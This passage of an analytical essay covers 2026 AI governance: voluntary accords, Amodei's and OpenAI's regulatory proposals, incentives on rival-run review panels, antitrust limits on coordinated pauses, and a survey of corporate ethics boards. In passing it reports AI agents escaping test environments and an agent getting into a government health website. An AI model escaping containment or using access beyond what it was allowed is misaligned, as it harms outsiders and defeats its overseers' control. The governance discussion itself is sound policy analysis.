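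Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang raised the opposite objection, questioning the need for additional AI regulation. They have a point, because a bad standard can hold back useful work for years. Their companies also have commercial interests to protect. Meta competes with the three founders, and Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models, so slower training could reduce its sales.

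### The White House accord

Both Meta and Nvidia did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The accord is voluntary. On 3 December the six companies met members of the administration's AI task force and accepted some dates, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

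- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

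The accord goes further than the reported plan for the authority because its controls on unexpected access cover tests and training runs as well as finished products. That summer's incidents all happened during tests or training runs. The accord also includes Meta. But each company hires its own auditor and answers to a committee of its own board, and nobody can force a signatory to meet the deadlines. If the authority opens in early 2027, it could at least make the six sets of controls comparable by publishing a common test.

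Companies have had many sets of principles to sign up to. On 4 December King Charles presented another, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, to executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). Hassabis supported the principles, under which developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The drafters did not intend the principles to shape future regulation.

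### Amodei's case for a law

Amodei once had more faith in voluntary action. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. For example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

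Embedded evaluators are a fair test of this theory. Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit them, so the pressure partly worked. But OpenAI's agreements were narrower, which suggests that a competitor may match what a company announces more closely than the terms it agrees to.

In the new essay Amodei asks for legislation, because he thinks voluntary measures by individual companies are not enough and only a law can make all of them comply, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

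1. Developers would have to assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party would test models and audit developers. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could stop a release, a training run or internal use under a clear procedure.
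3. Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
4. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. Models would have to meet safety and security standards that matched their capabilities, and the authorities could halt the training or deployment of a model that fell short.

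Amodei's proposal covers the experiments that the planned authority would mostly miss. A regulator with these powers could have asked about OpenAI's research prototype before the cyber tests began, if someone had recognised it as a frontier model. Amodei would also let states set stricter rules in many areas and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even when they had followed the regulations.

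Anthropic could benefit from such a law because it already does some of what the law would require, so its competitors would face more of the new costs. It had also listed on the stock market only eleven days earlier. These are reasons to examine the details closely, but the principles would also apply to Anthropic, and a state agency could refuse its training runs.

In *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, a report from the progressive news site Common Dreams, AI safety experts argue that the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Neither side's proposal has become law. Tam notes several bipartisan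 bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had passed.

### OpenAI's case for agreed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, laboratories would agree on the limits and raise them as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing a threshold.

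The founders also say that OpenAI lost ground to competitors when it paused alone in September, and that without shared standards, a company that slows down cannot know whether the others are slowing down too. This is probably the best argument for a joint authority. Its staff could look inside each company and confirm that a promised pause was real, which a rival cannot do. Oddly, checking pauses is not among the authority's reported functions.

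OpenAI suggests measuring the thresholds partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the words that actually appear, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n). Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure of capability.

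Perplexity has one advantage for reviewing experiments, which is that developers can measure it during pre-training. They could agree to stop at a certain value and seek review before continuing. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking in later training without reaching the agreed value. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

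The founders do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Their plan depends on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. Amodei's plan requires legislation that Congress has not passed. In the meantime, a joint authority is the only one of these ideas the companies could carry out by themselves.

### If rivals voted on an experiment

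If the authority went further than the reports suggest and approved dangerous experiments in advance, the simplest arrangement would be a panel of company experts. A hypothetical panel of three members, A, B and C, shows what could go wrong.

Company A wants to test how well a new model can attack computer networks, with some safeguards switched off. There is a 1% chance that the model escapes and does $500 million of damage to outsiders, so the expected harm is $5 million. The test would reveal faults that A can fix before release, a benefit to society worth $8 million, so the panel should approve it. If the chance of escape were 4%, the expected harm would be $20 million and the panel should refuse.

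A cannot vote on its own proposal, so reviewers from B and C decide. We assume for now that each reviewer does what is best for their employer.

- B sells to the same customers as A. If the panel refuses the test, A's launch slips by a month and B earns an extra $20 million. B has no proposals of its own coming up.
- C would earn only $6 million from the delay. But its own proposal comes before the panel next month and is worth $30 million to it. C's reviewer thinks that a vote against A would make A 50 percentage points more likely to block that proposal, an expected loss of $15 million.

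B's reviewer votes no and C's votes yes. In general, a reviewer gains from refusing if G > q × V, where G is his company's profit from the rival's delay, V is the value of his company's next proposal, and q is how much refusing raises the chance of losing that proposal. The formula doesn't include the experiment's danger, so B's reviewer would refuse both the 1% test and the 4% test, and C's would pass both. The panel would therefore block a worthwhile test if approval must be unanimous, or let a bad one through if one vote is enough.

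If the companies had to share the cost of any damage, as reactor operators do, the danger would again be part of the calculation. Suppose each pays a third. For the test with a 4% chance of escape, C's expected share is about $6.7 million, which is still too little to outweigh its fear of retaliation. If the chance of escape were 10%, C's share would be about $16.7 million and its reviewer would vote no. B's reviewer would still refuse everything, because sharing losses only gives him another reason to be cautious.

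Real reviewers are not this calculating. OpenAI and Anthropic treated each other's models fairly in their 2025 exchange, and most engineers would hesitate to approve a test they thought dangerous. But incentives can still influence honest reviewers. The evidence on a new experiment is usually uncertain, so a reviewer can easily find a competitor's safeguards a little less convincing than their own company's.

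### Recusal, independent staff and published reasons

University boards require members with a conflict of interest to recuse themselves from a decision. This works when most members have no stake in the outcome. Both reviewers on this panel have a stake, so if they recused themselves, nobody would be left to vote. Adding members would help only if they included experts whose employers had no stake in the result. Nvidia's experts would not qualify, because Nvidia gains when any of its customers does more training.

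A secret ballot, which looks like a milder remedy, would stop the exchange of favours but leave the panel too strict. If A never learns how C voted, C has no retaliation to fear and q falls to zero. But C still gains $6 million from the delay, so its reviewer now has a reason to refuse every proposal, as B's does.

Independent staff would remove both incentives, because they would earn nothing from A's delay and have no proposals of their own. The authority would still need money, however. If it had a budget of $60 million a year, each company paid a third, and any of them could leave, then a refusal of A's test that made A 10 percentage points more likely to leave would lose the authority an expected $2 million a year. That is a tenth of B's stake in the decision, and the staff would not lose it personally, but it always pushes them towards approval. The companies could reduce this pressure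 by paying several years in advance, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Barring staff from working for a member company for a year or two after they leave the authority would also help, though it would make recruitment harder.

The Authority's staff would know less than the companies' engineers about how the newest models work. They could question engineers from companies B and C about containment methods without telling them whose experiment was under review. The engineers might guess, because the field is so small, and they could still give slanted advice, but they would no longer vote on the experiment.

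If the authority publishes its reasons, people can look for bias by comparing its decisions. Bias is harder to detect in a single case, because almost any refusal can sound responsible when the worst outcome is $500 million of damage. But if the authority had approved a similar test at B three months earlier, A could ask what was different. Some details would have to be withheld, though the authority could publish them later or show them only to an outside auditor. It should probably give the panel's reasons without saying how each member voted, so that a disappointed company would not know whom to punish.

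The reasons would also mean more if the members had agreed beforehand on a limit, such as a 2% maximum chance of escape for any test. B's reviewer could no longer reject a 1% test just because it was risky. He could still claim that the true chance was 3%, so the authority's own staff would have to make the estimate.

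## What the law lets competing developers agree on

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a maximum chance of escape for any test, they would be competitors agreeing on what each may develop. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Breaking it can be a crime, and customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss.

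The rule does not apply to a company that acts alone. Anthropic was free to postpone its training run in November as long as it had not arranged the delay with a rival. But companies can't avoid the rule by handing a decision to a joint body, because a court can treat that body's rules as an agreement among the members who control it.

### Outright condemnation and the rule of reason

Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so US courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or *per se*, because these almost always do harm. Competitors may not fix prices, divide up customers or jointly limit how much they produce. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the defendants cannot defend it by arguing that the prices were fair.

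Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under what lawyers call the rule of reason:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or reducing quality.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for instance by making products easier to compare.
3. The plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

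Safety fits awkwardly into the second step, which is about benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the society was treating competition itself as the problem. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, thinks this ruling arguably stops agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. AI developers would probably do better to argue that a common safety test helps customers trust a model from an unfamiliar company.

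### Four things a joint body might do

Sharing incident reports is the safest kind of agreement. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs or strategic plans. A report that agents had escaped through a badly configured test environment is similar information. Sharing it would be riskier if it also revealed when the model was due for release, but the authority's staff could remove such details before passing the report on.

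Even so, companies have been wary. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation (training a model on a competitor's outputs) and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, argues that company lawyers will not let researchers call their counterparts at other companies while the law is unclear. The article was written by people who had helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject, and it concedes that rivalry also limits cooperation. Still, Meserole's testimony suggests that legal uncertainty can discourage even the kind of exchange that officials say is allowed.

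Writing test standards is usually lawful too, though courts will look at who wrote them and why. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge a qualifying standards body's work by the rule of reason. If the body loses a case but notified the authorities in time, it owes only actual damages, not triple. To qualify, it must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, and offer due process and appeals. Three large developers writing rules for everyone else might not meet those conditions. The Act also doesn't protect the companies that take part in the standards body's work.

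Refusing to certify a member's model is legally riskier, because a competitor may gain from the refusal. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device served on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler safety code. He helped arrange an official letter implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. A reviewer at one AI developer who votes on another's experiment has much the same incentive as the executive had.

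The legal risk also grows with the value of the certificate. Refusing to certify a model is close to publishing an opinion if the developer can sell the model without a certificate. But if the members persuade cloud companies or insurers not to deal with uncertified developers, a court could treat that as an illegal boycott. This makes self-governance difficult, because a penalty strong enough to discipline a member is also more likely to lead to a lawsuit. Independent staff, criteria fixed in advance, written reasons and a right of appeal would make a refusal easier to defend. FINRA, the brokers' body, can go further because federal law gives it a role and the SEC supervises it.

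Agreeing to delay training is the riskiest of the four. It restricts both what the companies will sell and how fast they innovate, so a court might treat it as a limit on output and condemn it outright. The court might instead apply the rule of reason, because no judge had seen such an arrangement before. The companies would then have to argue that less competition was a good thing, which is close to the argument the engineers lost.

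*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. The pauses could be voluntary, follow from an agreement between developers, depend on a shared auditor's tests, or be required by law. Alaga and Schuett found the idea promising but counted competition law among the main obstacles.

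The other developers' pause is the difficult step. A company can decide on its own to stop if its model fails a published test, and can announce that decision. If it promises its rivals to stop whenever one of *their* models fails, it has made an agreement with them. A shared auditor would make the pauses easier to verify but would not remove the agreement. If a statute required the pauses, developers would not need to agree on them with their competitors.

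Less drastic plans can raise the same problem. Just Security gives the example of several companies that want to let the government examine unreleased models for longer than the 30 days in a recent executive order. Each might be willing to wait only if its competitors did too, but an agreement to wait would be a joint delay.

### Asking the authorities first

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, so they suit the founding rules of a joint authority much better than a pause that must start within days. The authority could, for example, submit its certification and appeals procedures before it opened.

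A favourable answer does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, though Mondaq notes that courts may find it persuasive. General guidance is scarcer because the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of the Justice Department's competition division in September 2026, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern, and the department was considering new guidance. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

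### European Union law

An American opinion or exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could argue that they would be holding back a technology that might cause harm, whereas the carmakers held back one that reduced it. Article 101 exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. A shared test could meet those conditions more easily than a joint pause. Fladgate reports that in September 2026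 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. Her statement is encouraging for the companies but does not exempt them from Article 101.

### The waiver dispute

In his September essay, Dario Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which he did not think officials had to join. He also wrote that he hoped for limits on the rate of AI progress, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but a waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover an agreement to slow down. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

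"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told an audience in Washington on 15 September. He worried that the leading companies would get rules that kept newcomers out and permission to cooperate among themselves. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to the Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the industry's request a ruse.

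Ferguson's concern is a good reason to be careful about certification and joint delays, which could easily hurt a smaller developer. It is a weaker objection to sharing incident reports, especially if smaller companies receive them too.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, reportedly thought the company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without an antitrust waiver. Sam Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation". Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because the companies can probably discuss test methods under existing law but would take a serious risk by agreeing on a pace.

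Former officials were also sceptical. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing law could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the Justice Department's competition division, said legitimate safety and security work needed no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Kanter's view is reassuring for companies that share warnings, but a company considering a joint pause still has to guess whether a court would find it legitimate.

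Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted official guidance. One preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber picked the experts and published no count, so their answers are more useful as arguments than as a poll.

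### A lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September, without waiting for the government to decide, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs rely mainly on public evidence. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also cites a July statement signed by senior employees of several laboratories. The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety,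 and object only to companies agreeing with each other to do so.

Proving an agreement may be hard. Executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything, and OpenAI's founders later complained that their company had fallen behind by pausing alone in September, which would be odd if everyone had agreed to pause. But the companies' internal messages could still reveal an agreement, and even a weak case is expensive to defend. The suit also shows why reassurance from regulators may not satisfy a company's lawyers, since a private plaintiff can sue anyway.

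### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July, before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would cover much of this. Banks's office (2026), in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. But the risks listed in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) go far beyond spying and include AI that helps to build weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, escapes human control or dangerously improves itself.

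The bill would protect companies when they exchange information or assistance about a listed risk. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI, if the companies first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, so a joint pause could begin the same day.

Several conditions would guard against abuse. If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk, though an "insubstantial part" of the action could serve another purpose. It would need internal controls on how it used what it learned. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an arrangement that would probably increase the risks overall, for instance by letting a foreign competitor catch up.

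The bill may not adequately protect smaller rivals. It expressly rules out boycotts, price-fixing and dividing up markets under its protection for sharing information, but not under its protection for agreements to delay. It also doesn't specify that companies may limit only their own AI. A group of large developers might therefore claim protection for a rule that kept a smaller one from releasing a model. They would still have to prove that the rule's only purpose was safety, which should stop the worst abuses, but an explicit ban on boycotts under both protections would be safer.

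The Justice Department also could not release the notices to the public, so outsiders might not learn of a joint delay unless the companies announced it. Some secrecy is sensible when a notice describes a weakness that an attacker could use. The bill could still require a short public statement disclosing the delay and its expected length.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* still listed it as only introduced. Its supporters had also tried to get an exemption through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow one, and Representative Bob Latta offered similar language in the House in June. Experts were still debating in November whether Congress should create an exemption,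 which suggests that none had passed.

Congress has passed such a law quickly before. It protected sharing information about cyber threats in 2015, 20 months after the agencies' statement. But that law does not cover the new AI risks, and in February 2026 Congress extended it only to the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Laws that could support private review

An exemption would let developers cooperate but would not require them to accept a reviewer's decision. Several state, federal and foreign measures could put some pressure on them.

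California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to seek a certificate, which would have given them a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That defence matters mostly once a model can hurt users, so developers would have had little reason to submit early experiments. A developer that was refused could have released its model without the defence or applied to another approved body, just as drug companies can apply to another commercial review board.

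AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to register with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. This might expose a careless auditor, but the bill does not choose auditors for companies, require review before experiments or penalize bad results. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up independent oversight and asked an expert group to recommend, within two months, ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.

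The yearly compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 go further, but they can cover training runs and internal tests only if the developer already has duties concerning them. An audit will also usually find a broken rule after the experiment is over. The auditor cannot refuse an experiment in advance, although a bad report could help the state act against the company. Companies normally hire their own auditors, and developers in Illinois may do the same.

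Dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is one of the federal proposals. The bipartisan bills that Tam summarises differ in how early they would intervene. Some would require evaluations before deployment, which would miss a research prototype that the company never meant to deploy. Others would require a way to suspend or shut down a dangerous system, which could apply to a training run if the law defined "system" broadly enough. A federal law that backs private review would need to define "system" and specify who appoints the reviewer and whether work must stop after a refusal.

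Australia announced the broadest of these plans on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The government plans to create a regulator for frontier developers that operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the planned duties, including security controls at every stage of development, independent evaluation of models and rapid reporting of incidents. Companies that fail to comply would face "significant penalties".

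The security duty would therefore cover experiments before release, and a developer could not turn evaluators away, as Anthropic did with the UK institute. But the government has not published a draft law. It has not decided who would choose the evaluators, how much they would see, whether a bad evaluation could stop a training run, or whether regulators could use a company's own incident report against it. If regulators can, companies may report less, and a joint body that collects incident reports would also have trouble getting them.

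## How the cases compare: practice, public trust and survival

Australia's plan still needs a law, and in the meantime the leading AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much power their reviewers have and how long to keep them. The table below compares the review bodies that companies, universities and industries have tried. A dash means the answer is unclear.

| Body | Appointed by | What triggers a review | Binding? | Paid by | What it publishes | Lifespan and ending |
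|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH recombinant DNA committee | NIH | Certain DNA experiments, later gene therapy | At first, for grant holders; the director had the last word | US government | Most gene therapy debates | 1974–2019; NIH ended its reviews as redundant |
| Local biosafety committees | Each institution | Recombinant DNA work there | Yes, through grant conditions | The institution | Varies | Since 1976; still running |
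| Facebook's research review group | Facebook | A research lead refers a sensitive study | Yes, by unanimous vote | Facebook | Its procedure, no totals | Documented from 2014 to 2016 |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Stanford faculty | A grant proposal the funder wants to support | No, but it can hold up the grant | Stanford | Totals and an evaluation | Since 2020; still running |
| NeurIPS ethics review | Conference organisers | A reviewer's flag | No | Volunteers give their time | Numbers of flags, some reviews | Since 2020; still running |
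| Zurich faculty ethics committee | The university | A researcher's request | No | The university | – | In place by 2024; still running |
| DeepMind's Ethics Board | DeepMind and Google | The creation of AGI | Reportedly, by contract | – | Nothing | Agreed by 2014; fate unclear |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Mustafa Suleyman | Standing review of the division | No | – | Reports | From 2016; Google took over the division in 2018 |
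| Google's external council | Google | No set agenda | No | – | Nothing | One week in 2019; Google closed it after protests over members |
| Google DeepMind's internal committee, later council | The company | New projects, papers and collaborations | – | The company | Selected cases | In place by 2020; apparently running under a new name |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon, then the board itself | A new AI product with serious ethical risks | No | Axon | Three reports in four years | 2018–2022; nine members resigned and it disbanded |
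| Axon's advisory council | Axon | A few products a year | No | – | No reports in its first year | Since 2022; apparently running |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review | Microsoft | Any of three risk criteria | It sets requirements; who settles disputes is unclear | Microsoft | Yearly totals and examples | Grew out of a 2017 committee; still running |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board | Both companies | A model reaches a capability threshold | On paper | Both companies | – | From 2021; fate unclear |
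| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | Test results on dangerous capabilities | No, management decides | OpenAI | The rules it applies | In place by 2025; still running |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of directors | Major releases | It can delay a release | OpenAI | – | Since 2024; still running |
| Anthropic's risk review | Anthropic | Every three to six months, and some new models | Yes, but the chief executive is one of the two deciders | Anthropic | Risk Reports, with omissions | Current form since 2026; still running |
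| INPO | US nuclear operators | A site visit about every two years | No, but grades affect insurance | The operators | Neither reports nor grades | More than 45 years; still running |
| FINRA | Formed from two industry regulators | Inspections and complaints | Yes, subject to the SEC | Member firms | Penalties and a register of brokers | Since 2007, in a system from 1938; still running |
| Commercial medical review boards | Their owners; the sponsor picks the board | A trial on people | Yes, by law | The sponsor | – | Most still running; Coast closed after a federal test |

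The organisation under review pays for most of these bodies and often picks the reviewers too. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, argues that nondisclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for work can compromise auditors hired by technology companies. It recommends that a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. This proposal is modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. A similar board for AI could make companies change auditors regularly and ban auditors from selling them other services, which would rule out Accenture's present arrangement with Anthropic. None of the AI bodies in the table works this way.

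The three outside panels that DeepMind, Google and Axon set up between 2016 and 2019 lost their role within about four years. Most of the internal bodies are still running. Insiders may simply be more useful to the company, but they are also less likely to embarrass it.

### What the reviews changed

Few reviews are known to have stopped anything. Two commercial medical boards rejected the fake trial that investigators submitted, and NeurIPS rejected one paper in 2021. Axon dropped a social media tool after its board objected, and held back face matching and its armed drone for a time. The largest halts, at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, seem to have been management decisions.

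Cases where review changed a project are easier to find. Advice from reviewers or their advisers changed the design of Microsoft's radiology tool, what DeepMind released with AlphaFold, and a Stanford team's plans for AI tutors. In all three cases, the advice came before the design or release was final.

Other reviews led only to discussion. The Zurich researchers went ahead with their experiment despite their committee's doubts. Nishi and colleagues traced papers that had been flagged for ethics concerns and found that most had only wording changes, if any.

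These examples can't show how often each outcome occurs, because companies choose which cases to describe. Interviews with the people who do this work are a useful check.

### Ethics staff inside technology companies

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at companies that had more than 1,000 employees and were based or had sizeable offices in California. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight US companies. Many interviewees advised product teams and did not sit on a formal board, so their work resembles that of Microsoft's reviewers more than Axon's.

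They had more influence over finding problems than over fixing them. Measuring a fault causes a product team little trouble, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that the instructions three months before a major launch had been, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Another interviewee's team got a fairness measure added to the software that compares versions of a product, but could not make anyone act on the results. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

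Timing made a large difference. Ali's interviewees had good experiences when teams consulted them while still deciding what to build. But teams often came to them after training the model and just before launch, when any serious objection threatened the deadline.

Some companies made review a routine part of every release, alongside privacy and security checks. Named people had to approve each stage, so product teams knew the review was coming and had to think about possible harms in advance. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before release and put off slower ones to a later version. At companies without such a routine, ethics staff relied on friendly contacts in product teams. Reorganisations, so frequent that one intern had three bosses in three months, broke those contacts.

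Employers also tended to reward launches, revenue and the time users spent on a product. A harm that never happened is hard to measure, so ethics staff often presented their concerns as matters of product quality or legal compliance. One staff member rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. This approach gets results, but Ahlawat and colleagues found that concerns which fit neither description rarely got priority. Concerns about a dangerous internal test could easily fit neither, because the test may break no law and no customer sees it.

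The evidence has limits. The researchers found many interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, and people with a grievance may have been keener to talk. Ali's team approached more than 150 people, of whom 25 agreed to talk and many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements. Only four of the 25 worked outside ethics, and one of the study's authors worked at Google. The latest of the three sets of interviews dates from 2023 and concerns products, not the training of frontier models. But the three teams worked separately and heard much the same complaints about authority and deadlines.

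### The public relations charge

Critics say that companies set up ethics bodies mainly to look responsible. The timing often fits, since Facebook created its panel after the outcry over its news feed experiment and Google announced its council after the protests over Project Maven. Nearly all of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, and one engineer said that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". At industry events, the researchers routinely heard people describe ethics work as a way to stave off regulation. Ali and colleagues draw on a theory of organisations that would explain this. Under the theory, a company facing pressure adopts a visible policy to satisfy outsiders but keeps it separate from its main business, so the policy, the daily practice and the results have little to do with one another.

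The companies' defenders can reply that reviewers do their best work before anyone outside the company has heard of the product. Metcalf and colleagues concede part of this, noting that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Ali and colleagues also think "ethics washing" is too simple a description, because ethics staff do get products changed, though inconsistently and mostly by persuasion. Some bodies were also poorly suited to publicity, such as DeepMind's 2014 board, whose members the company would not name.

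The reply is plausible, but a company whose reviewers never object to anything could say the same. Why a company founded a body is also a separate question from what the body did. Axon probably enjoyed the good publicity from its board, but it still gave up a product on the board's advice. A company that wanted to answer its critics could publish how many projects its reviewers had refused, changed or approved unchanged, and let an outsider check the figures. Microsoft already counts the cases it receives, so this should not be difficult.

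Secrecy about refusals also limits what companies can learn from one another. Metcalf and colleagues argue that companies learn mostly from one another's public scandals, so they all guard against the same few disasters and share the same blind spots. They also warn that a review procedure can make people too comfortable. They cite Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that engineers and managers followed their risk procedures conscientiously but gradually came to treat signs of trouble as acceptable. OpenAI's on-call staff may have made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they let a cyber test continue after an alert.

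### Whom the public trusts

Companies that hope ethics bodies will win the public's trust are starting from a low level of trust. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic published the results alongside its own policy proposals, but other pollsters have found similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

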